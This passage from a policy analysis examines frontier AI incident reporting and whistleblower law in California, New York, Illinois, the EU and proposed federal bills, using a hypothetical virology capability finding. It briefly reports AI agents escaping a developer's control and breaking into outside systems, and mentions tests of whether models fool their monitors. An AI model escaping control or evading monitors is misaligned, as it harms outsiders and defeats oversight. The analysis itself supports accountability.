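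Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety framework, and leaves other violations to policies that were not public when AIWI reviewed it. Outside evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it, which helps fill a gap in SB 53. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches, which would suit someone who has a worrying result but doesn't know whether it breaks a rule. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. A dangerous finding that involved no breach of the company's commitments might end up in the forum, which seems inadequate for handling it.

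Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that the code of conduct of Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, covered Google DeepMind's staff, and that Meta had an integrity line. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported.

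A company can have a decent whistleblowing policy without publishing it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, on criteria with scores as high as 10. Google came first despite scoring only 2 for making its policy accessible. Meta averaged 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The scores predate OpenAI's January policy and Anthropic's March update, so they describe the industry's starting point better than its present state.

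### When the company counts as knowing

A reporting deadline runs from a starting point, often called *discovery* in law. Suppose an employee reports a danger on day 0, triage ends on day 3, the company confirms the danger on day 12, and an executive hears about it on day 20. If the danger is reportable, the deadline depends on which of these events counts as discovery.

| Discovery is when | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
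|---|---|---|
| The employee reports the danger (day 0) | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| The company confirms it (day 12) | Day 15 | Day 27 |
| An executive is told (day 20) | Day 23 | Day 35 |

The starting point matters more than the length of the deadline. Replacing a 15-day limit with a 72-hour one moves the deadline 12 days earlier, but counting from the executive's briefing instead of the employee's report moves it 20 days later. In the virologist's case, a 15-day limit counted from the briefing would end on day 35, the day of the launch. A legislature that shortened the limit without clearly defining discovery could get later reports than before.

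California counts its 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident but does not define "discovering." In the example, the state could argue that discovery happened on day 0 or day 3, while the company could argue for day 12 or day 20. Illinois is clearer because its 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That would probably happen before day 12 in the example, since a reasonable belief requires less than confirmation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) uses the same test but also allows the 72 hours to run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The sensible reading is that the deadline runs from whichever comes first, but a company that had waited for its own determination would surely argue otherwise.

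Neither Illinois nor New York specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but the extent of that attribution should not be left to litigation after an emergency. A rule on imputed knowledge would settle it in advance. Under the consumer product version, the company would be treated as knowing on day 0 if the virologist made the report, since she understood her result. If the report came from a contractor who had noticed something odd, and a triage specialist was the first to see what it meant, the date would perhaps be day 3. In either case, the company could no longer argue that it first knew on day 20.

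Imputed knowledge alone could be too strict. With a 72-hour limit, the virologist's company would have to report by day 3, before anyone had repeated her test, and a regulator would receive many results that didn't hold up. The law could deal with this by allowing a limited time for investigation. The 72 hours would start when the company confirms the danger or ten days after a competent employee learns of it, whichever is earlier. In the example, they would start on day 10, and the report would be due on day 13, a day after confirmation. A company that took 40 days to confirm the same danger would still have to report on day 13, so it couldn't postpone the report by investigating slowly. All three state laws let a developer amend its first report.

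If the discovery of OpenAI's compromised server on 5 July had counted as confirmation, a 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. If OpenAI could first have spent ten days working out what the intrusion meant, the report would have been due on 18 July, after the breach. A company should therefore be able to use the capped period to check whether something happened or whether a result holds, but not to debate how much it matters. This rule would work best with triggers based on facts that an inspector can check.

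### Lawyers, managers and unwritten warnings

A well-defined deadline is of little use if the warning changes or disappears before it reaches the person who must report it. This might happen if company lawyers handle the warning, among other reasons. LawAI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's legal team, whose duty is to the company. AIWI quotes similar advice from the National Whistleblower Center, which notes that company lawyers who receive complaints don't have to pass them to the government. OpenAI has since given its compliance team the central role, though AIWI still finds that team's independence unclear.

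Companies need lawyers to determine what the statute covers and when the deadline falls. The lawyers should advise the executive who decides whether to report, but they should not control which warnings reach that executive. The company should also keep the factual record separate from legal advice. AIWI notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. The privilege generally protects communications with a lawyer and not the underlying facts, but if every account of those facts is in a message to a lawyer, a regulator may struggle to establish who knew what and when.

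Managers can weaken a warning without lying. The virologist might write that the model helped with most variations of a step where beginners usually fail. Her manager might report "some concerning answers before filters", which is true, and the summary sent to an executive might list biological risk as "being addressed". General Motors went further by advising its employees to avoid the word "defect". The best protection is to send the original report up unchanged, with any comments attached, and to let its author see the summary that goes to the executive. SB 53 helps by requiring that officers and directors receive the disclosures themselves, but this applies only to reports made through the special channel, and most findings start as ordinary work passed to a manager.

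Some warnings are never written down. An engineer who expects her messages to turn up in a lawsuit may prefer to telephone, and a manager may encourage her to. A deadline that starts with a document, as in the nuclear rules, gives them another reason not to write. The intake team should accept spoken warnings and write the dated note itself. Imputing an employee's knowledge to the company also removes much of the benefit of not writing, since the deadline starts when a competent employee understands the danger. The date would be harder to prove without a document, so investigators should be suspicious if an alarming test leads to several meetings and no notes.

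### Whether a named officer should certify each decision

Requiring an executive's signature would make someone responsible for the decision. An executive who has to sign is more likely to read the evidence, and the regulator knows whom to question. Nuclear law already provides for a responsible officer. In AI, an early State Senate version of New York's bill would have required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The EU code presumes that a large company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. Illinois will require developers to name a contact person, but that person's only stated job is to receive the government's inquiries.

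Requiring an officer to certify every decision would probably go too far. A large laboratory constantly produces troubling results, and an officer with hundreds of certificates to sign would soon stop reading them. A company could also give the job to someone too junior to delay a launch, who would then take the blame for other people's decisions.

A better rule would require the officer to sign every report and every decision not to report a case that the first assessment had marked as possibly reportable. The intake team could close the other cases, and the officer could review a sample of them. The officer would certify having read the original warning, consulted a named expert and recorded any disagreement, but not that the model was safe, because nobody could guarantee that. Signing without reading the file should be an offence, but an honest mistake about the danger should not. The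 deadline should keep running if the officer is away or undecided, and a deputy should be able to sign. The virologist's manager could still argue that the filters would be enough, but an executive with no responsibility for launches would have to agree in writing before the company could decide not to report.

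## Filing the report: recipient, deadline and contents

Once an officer has signed a report, the company has to send it to the right body by the deadline. A company that sells its models worldwide may have to send it to several bodies.

### Current duties and deadlines

The EU deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, as METR summarises it. The code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, must still report without undue delay and show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act.

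| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers of any size | Frontier developers of any size, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state | Frontier developers of any size | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
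| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
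| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Amended report, optional | Amended report, optional | Amended report, optional | Intermediate reports at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

Two of these laws took their final form in 2026. New York's governor signed the last amendments on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The California column follows the Act as passed in 2025, which the legal database AGORA reproduces (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). On 24 August, a week before the Legislature's session ended, Constantin reported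 OpenAI's request to strengthen that Act, so lawmakers had very little time to act on it in 2026.

Under these deadlines, a company's home state can be the last to receive a report. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a Californian company learns that one of its agents has escaped its control and cut the power to a European hospital, killing a patient. If more people are in immediate danger, the company must alert a suitable authority by 2 March. Its EU report is due on 3 March, and its New York and Illinois reports on 4 March. Its California report is not due until 16 March. Most companies would probably send everything at once, but California's law would not require it.

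The 24-hour rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, and three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened. A company that foresaw an attack but had seen no injury would usually not have to report within 24 hours. The company must also work out which authority is appropriate for the incident, so it should prepare a list of telephone numbers in advance.

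State law requires so little in the report itself that a company could comply in a few sentences. California's and New York's reporting forms must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Illinois law puts the same four items on its form but requires the developer to supply only the first three.

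That is reasonable for a report due in 72 hours, when the company may know very little, but none of the three states ever requires more. A company could write that it did not yet know the cause, discover it a month later and never report it. The EU code requires reports to include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns found through monitoring, and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. Under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, companies should also provide a root-cause analysis and an after-action report and, as Hoefer notes, strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The states could copy the EU's schedule of follow-up reports without changing anything else in their laws.

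### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 imposes one duty to report to the state that doesn't depend on an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. New York and Illinois have copied this duty. It is the closest state law comes to a finding trigger, because it may require a company to disclose a danger before anything has gone wrong.

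The duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A heavily funded laboratory that has no product to sell yet does not have to file summaries, even if its internal models are as capable as any other developer's.

California also lets a developer set its own schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the developer notifies the Office in writing. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois Act both require the regulator to agree to any alternative schedule. Even three months is a long time in this industry. Claude Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks, and a period that long can begin and end between two summaries.

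The most important limit is the phrase "any assessment", which means that a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. It can't stop making them, because the safety framework it has to follow must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. But it largely decides how often to assess the risk and how deeply. A monitoring alert or test result that never becomes part of an assessment need not appear in a summary. For example, OpenAI's discovery of the compromised server in July 2026 would have reached the state this way only if somebody had treated it as evidence about catastrophic risk and not just as a security problem. Illinois will have a further gap for a year, because it will require summaries from 2027 but frameworks only from 2028.

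The virologist's result might qualify. Her main worry is what customers would do with the model, but the test version has no filters, so any employee with access could ask it the same questions. If her company assesses the risk of misuse by its own staff, the result belongs in the next summary. But the company might not send that summary until weeks after the launch, and it could describe the result in one bland sentence, although SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

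### What a summary should contain

None of the state laws specifies what a summary must contain. Two papers from 2026 propose contents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reports under SB 53, New York's law and the EU code. It recommends that developers write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue that the model is safe to use and give indicators for each combination of risk factor and route to harm. It can generally concentrate on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Developers should share indicators of insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

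Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the model is related to the company's public models, where it is far ahead of them, how it scores on tests of automated AI research, and what share of the company's internal model use it accounts for.
- **Usage:** which tasks the model performs, how long it works without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
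- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, whether staff have tried to make it fool its monitors, and how it scores on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, which behaviour it watches for and what it plans to do on seeing it.

The paper counts a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible because a model that helps to train its successor doesn't become less risky when it is released. A regulator should interpret "internal use" the same way, or companies could drop their most important internal models from the summaries as soon as they released them.

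Companies have reasons to resist such questions. Charnock and colleagues accept that the answers could reveal research strategy, and that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. They propose publishing only broad summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also acknowledge that the tests are expensive to run, and suggest reporting scores at each major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

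The scores are probably the least useful part of the list. The paper notes that the best models may be close to the maximum on the tests it recommends, and a test that every model passes can't show which models are more dangerous. The questions about human oversight should remain useful for longer. If the share of training changes that an expert reviewed fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent between two summaries, a regulator would have good reason to contact the company, whatever the test scores were.

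The two proposals work better together. *Risk Reporting* would have the company commit to an argument that a regulator can challenge, but a company arguing for its own model will naturally choose favourable evidence. The other proposal's factual questions make such selection harder. *Risk Reporting* also has better timing, because a new model can change the risk suddenly.

Charnock and colleagues' questions leave out the most direct one, which is what the company has found but not yet resolved. Each summary should list every unresolved finding, with its date and the name of the person responsible. The virologist's result would then appear even if the company thought its filters would work. This would bring periodic summaries much closer to a true finding trigger, though they would still be slow.

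### What the federal government demands

In the autumn of 2026 the White House began to demand incident reports, though no statute required them. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Six frontier developers joined the accord, and the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force to carry it out.

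The Force took a harder line after Anthropic disclosed Claude's visa applications in October, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force told Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building its reporting system.

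The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so "immediately" is a demand and not a legal deadline. The demand also lacks a definition of an incident and a starting point, so a company can't tell whether to call when an alert sounds or after it has confirmed what happened.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate with the government. A developer might report to avoid that, but an official can change his demands from one month to the next. A statute gives the company more certainty and is much harder for the next administration to drop.

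As of December 2026, California's law is the only one of these American measures that binds developers. The New York and Illinois laws will also bind them from 1 January 2027. The federal guidance on incidents is voluntary, and Representative Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act are only proposals.

Federal guidance could still become legally binding through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the substitute would then violate SB 53 by failing to meet it. The October guidance probably wouldn't qualify, because it only invites information sharing, while California requires reports by a deadline. Michael's process might qualify if it had a clear trigger and a time limit. Illinois's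 test would be harder to meet, because it also requires the federal rules to include independent audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. This requirement has no revenue threshold, so it would cover the heavily funded laboratory that does not have to send summaries to California. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers apply even if no harm has occurred. One of those three is loss of control, which would very probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

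It would not have covered the virologist's result, because a dangerous capability is not one of the four triggers. Under another provision, the largest developers, perhaps five companies, would have to retain an independent verification organisation, which would have 72 hours to refer certain dangers to the Commerce Department. The department could suspend a model if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that saw her result might report it even if her employer didn't, but only if the danger was serious enough.

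The required contents are as minimal as California's. A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. Later regulations could add to this list, but the bill doesn't oblige the department to write them, so the first reports could be very short.

The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. That would simplify filing, but the state-required summaries on internal use might be lost. The override doesn't depend on the federal duties remaining in force, so if a court struck down only those duties, companies could end up with no federal or state reporting duty. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the override if the federal duties are struck down.

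### Choosing a recipient

Reports under California's law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reporting portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page belongs to the agency's cybersecurity centre, which already enrols public bodies in a network for sharing cybersecurity information. The centre's staff should know how to respond to an AI agent that breaks into a computer system, but they are less obviously suited to handling a report about biological viruses.

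New York chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to receive reports. The department has experience supervising large companies and handling their confidential information, and it already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The new office can also write rules, which California's agency has very little power to do. But it can't send out an emergency team, and experience with banks won't help it judge whether a model could assist in making a weapon.

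Illinois sends each report to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, so the state can respond to the danger and consider enforcement at the same time. But a company that knows its first account is going straight to a prosecutor will probably have its lawyers remove anything the law doesn't require.

A national security agency could protect the details of the virology result better than most state offices, and could trace foreign hackers who stole a model. But it might keep a warning secret from the health officials or companies that needed it. Michael also has a conflict of interest, because his department buys AI systems and he has threatened to punish uncooperative laboratories.

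The EU's AI Office is the most specialised recipient. It already receives safety reports on individual models from companies that have signed the code, so it can compare an incident with what the developer predicted before launch. It would still have to call on national authorities in an emergency.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and one of the task force's leaders, may permit AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could easily understand the reports, but it would be a poor sole recipient because its members would be judging competitors and would all have an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet.

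The recipient should depend on the kind of report. In an emergency, the company should call whoever can act that day, as the three state laws already require. A finding that needs expert judgement should go to a specialist AI office, but the United States doesn't yet have a federal one with legal power to require reports. Until it does, a cybersecurity centre is a reasonable choice for reports of intrusions but a weak one for biological risks.

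The recipient also needs the power to pass a report on. California's agency may send one to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare intrusion, the agency could have told the U.S. government but would have had no express authority to tell Australia's. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include foreign governments. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that California also tells its officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing, while New York gives its officials more freedom.

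### One report for several authorities

A company that has just lost control of a model should spend its first three days dealing with the model, and a single filing would save it from filling out four versions of the same form. It would also reduce the risk that two regulators receive different accounts of one event, and make reports easier to compare. The three state forms already require the same four facts, so a shared form would need hardly any new law.

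Sending every report to a single agency to forward is a worse idea, because that agency could delay everyone else by leaving a report unread. Services Australia took nine days to get news of the Medicare breach to the prime minister's office, even though both are in the same government. The agency might also have political reasons not to forward a report about a company it relied on.

A developer that reports under a federal rule instead of New York's must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. California and Illinois have no such requirement and should adopt one, because they could otherwise stop learning of incidents if companies switched to a federal system.

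Even with a shared form, the company would have to check each law's reporting trigger, and the EU would still expect follow-up reports. The form could have a common first page and a short supplement for each authority. Dangerous technical details should go in a separate file, sent only to recipients that can store it securely, because every extra copy of the virology transcripts is another that could leak.

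### A first report and a later one

No state law requires the virologist's company to report her result, but a finding trigger would. In the version below, her test took place on day 0, a second expert confirmed the result on day 12, and the launch is due on day 35. All the figures are invented.

> **Initial report, day 13**
>
> **Subject:** We plan to release a general-purpose model to the public on day 35. Employees already use it.
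>
> **Known:** On day 0 a virologist on our staff tested the model without filters. It gave useful answers to 17 of 24 questions about one stage of growing a dangerous virus. On day 12 a second virologist repeated the test on the same version and judged 15 of the answers useful. About 300 employees had access to the unfiltered version.
>
> **Suspected:** Both virologists believe the answers would help a beginner through a stage at which most beginners fail. The product team believes the planned filters will block the questions.
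>
> **Unknown:** We have not tested the filters on these questions. We have searched employee logs for 10 of the last 60 days and found no similar questions. We have not tested the models we already sell.
>
> **Action:** We have limited access to the unfiltered version to 12 people. We will report again by day 27, even if our investigation is incomplete, and decide on the release by day 30.
>
> **Sensitive material:** We have not attached the questions and answers. Please tell us how to deliver them securely and give us a contact who understands biological risks.

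The manager's belief in the filters appears under "suspected" because nobody has tested it. He may be right, but a reader can see that the company has no evidence yet. The sentence about the logs states how much the company has searched, which makes "We found none" much less misleading. OpenAI later had to contradict what it first told Services Australia about credentials.

Fourteen days later, the company could report what it had learned:

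| Day 13 | Day 27 |
|---|---|
| The product team expects the filters to work | The filters blocked 22 of the 24 original questions, but only 13 of 24 reworded ones |
| The company has searched 10 days of logs | It has searched all 60 days; two employees had asked similar questions, both in authorised tests |
| Nobody has tested the models on sale | The current public model gave useful answers to 2 of the 24 questions |
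| The second virologist judged 15 answers useful | A government expert found errors in 4 of those that a beginner would probably miss |
| The launch date stands until day 30 | The company has postponed the launch until it improves the filters and repeats the test |

The later report shows that the model's advice is less reliable than the virologists thought, which makes the danger look smaller, but also that the filters are much easier to get around than the product team thought. The company should keep the first report unchanged and mark its corrections, so that the regulator can see what the company believed on day 13. It should also name the cause if it has found one, and say which questions remain open.

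If a state extended its law to findings like this one but kept its current follow-up rules, the company could stop reporting after the first report. The regulator would then know that the filters were untested, but not that they had failed.

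## Employees who report outside the company

If a company files a misleading report, or none at all, often only its own staff will know. They can tell an authority more safely if the company had a legal duty to report, because much American whistleblower law does not protect people who report dangers that break no law.

### The same concern with and without a duty

Suppose the virologist thinks the state should know about her result, and so does an engineer at her company who maintains the test computers and has read her memo. Both work in California, where the company currently has no clear duty to report the result before launch.

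SB 53 very probably protects the virologist as a covered employee. She needs reasonable cause for her fear, not proof that an epidemic would follow. But if the company fired her, its lawyers could argue that nobody could reasonably have expected more than 50 casualties. They could also argue that the model only repeated information from published papers, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly accessible information.

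The engineer is in a weaker position because he is probably not a covered employee. He would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects every employee but only for reporting a violation of the law. That section does not help him if the company has broken no law by keeping quiet.

Now suppose that California required companies to report such results, a second expert confirmed this one on day 12, and the report was due on day 13. If the company sends nothing, it is breaking the law from day 14, and both employees can report the violation.

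| | No company duty | Report due on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| What they would report | A danger | A missed deadline |
| Whom the law protects | The virologist | The virologist and the engineer |
| What they need reasonable cause to believe | That the model creates a specific and substantial danger of mass harm | That the company confirmed the result and did not report it |
| Outside recipients | The attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
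| What the state could do | Probably very little | Seek a penalty, if the duty carried one |

The last row may matter most, because the virologist could risk her job to inform an official who can't do anything about the danger. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

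The duty helps employees most when its trigger is factual. If the company had to report only results that "could materially help" someone build a weapon, the engineer would again have to make a judgment about virology. The duty also doesn't help him before the deadline. If he calls the attorney general on day 5, when a warning would be most useful, he is reporting a danger and not a violation. The EU Whistleblower Directive deals with this by also covering breaches that are very likely to occur, and American drafters could copy that provision.

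Even today, some warnings about danger are also reports of violations. An employee in any role can report that a developer has made materially false statements about catastrophic risk, failed to report a critical safety incident, or broken its own published safety framework. If the company broke a promise in its framework to delay any model that gave such answers, the engineer could report that.

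### Whom each law protects

| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| California: general law | Any employee | A violation of the law | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
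| Illinois: SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Covered employees | The same dangers, or a breach of SB 315 | The same recipients, plus the state's emergency agency |
| Illinois: Whistleblower Act | Any employee | A violation of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member; for breaches of SB 315, the Act names no recipient |
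| New York: general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, normally after trying to tell the employer |
| EU: Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | An internal channel, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |

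An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have protected any employee who reported a "critical risk", according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

It is unclear how narrow SB 53's final definition of a covered employee is. The whistleblower part of the law has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. LawAI notes that on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security could therefore be a covered employee, while a narrow reading might protect only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and an employee would have to risk reporting before knowing whether the law protects them.

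SB 53 is also unclear about who can receive employees' warnings about danger. Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't list that office as a recipient of these warnings. Luskin (2025) writes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law doesn't specify whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

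Illinois's general whistleblower law protects more people than its AI law. Sayidali and colleagues say most states protect only reports of violations and describe New York as the exception, but the Illinois Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger. The Act has no threshold of 50 casualties. Because the new clause on breaches of SB 315 doesn't specify a recipient, METR thinks it may even cover a disclosure to the press. But many of the people who test frontier models work in San Francisco, and they can't normally rely on Illinois employment law.

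New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. That law covers contractors and, according to LawAI, reports about significant harm to even one person.

The EU Directive protects people who report breaches, not dangers as such. This matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in Paris could reasonably report that launching a model with untested filters broke that rule. She could use the AI Office's online whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports. The Californian virologist could use the same tool, but METR explains that the Directive's protection applies to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 also does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports. If her employer has signed the EU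 code of practice, it has promised not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, but she might struggle to enforce that promise from California.

### Gaps in the protection

Contractors have the weakest position in California. Neither SB 53 nor the general law covers them, so a new reporting duty would not protect a contractor who revealed that a company had ignored it. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. Illinois also excludes independent contractors, using a strict test that Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* describes. Drafters could easily fix this. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm.

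SB 53 also uses two standards of belief. A covered employee may use the company's anonymous internal channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger, but the Act protects her from retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* for that belief. A junior tester who saw one alarming transcript might believe in good faith that there is a danger and use the channel properly. If the company identified and fired him, a court could find that one transcript did not give him reasonable cause. People with early, poorly supported doubts therefore have the least protection, although a company needs to hear from them while it can still investigate cheaply. The Legislature should protect any good-faith report made inside the company and keep the stricter standard for outside reports.

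Luskin goes further and considers SB 53's conditions so strict that many valid claims would fail. LawAI regards the "reasonable cause to believe" standard as fairly friendly to whistleblowers, and this seems right, since California's general whistleblower law uses it too. The high threshold for harm is the bigger problem. Read literally, the Act would not protect an employee who warned of a danger that could kill 49 people.

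Reporting outside the company does not guarantee anonymity either. The law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general must protect their confidentiality in the annual summary. But LawAI found no requirement that the outside channels keep an employee's identity confidential, and the state may pass the employee's report to other authorities.

California's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, is about half a per cent of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. A lawsuit should worry a company more. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. But Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensatory damages and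 allows arbitration agreements, which could keep a dispute out of open court.

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof was designed for this kind of dispute, but it probably wouldn't have helped her, because child safety is not on the Act's list of catastrophic risks.

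### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

An employee may also stay silent because she has signed a contract that seems to require it. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine the company for each improper agreement.

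The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding people from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report, or threatening to enforce one, can violate the rule. The rule would not obviously have helped an employee whose only concern was that a model was dangerous. She would have needed to connect the danger to a securities violation, for instance by showing that the company had misled investors about it.

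OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers. It removed them that spring, after press coverage of Kokotajlo's case, so the complaint did not prompt the change. The complaint does not appear to have led to a public penalty. OpenAI's policy of January 2026 lets staff report to the authorities without telling the company first. Since the start of that year, SB 53 has prohibited contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures.

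### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had pressed OpenAI about its agreements, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

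Neither version of Grassley's proposal had become law by late August 2026. The original bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Democrats will then take control of Congress. But the bill has supporters in both parties, so somebody may well reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues also report that three newer frontier AI bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in force.

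Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. An OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might escape and attack outsiders could have had a good claim to that protection. Under SB 53, she would have had to meet the much higher threshold of a catastrophic risk. Grassley's bill would also offer reinstatement and double back pay, and would prevent employers from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into arbitration.

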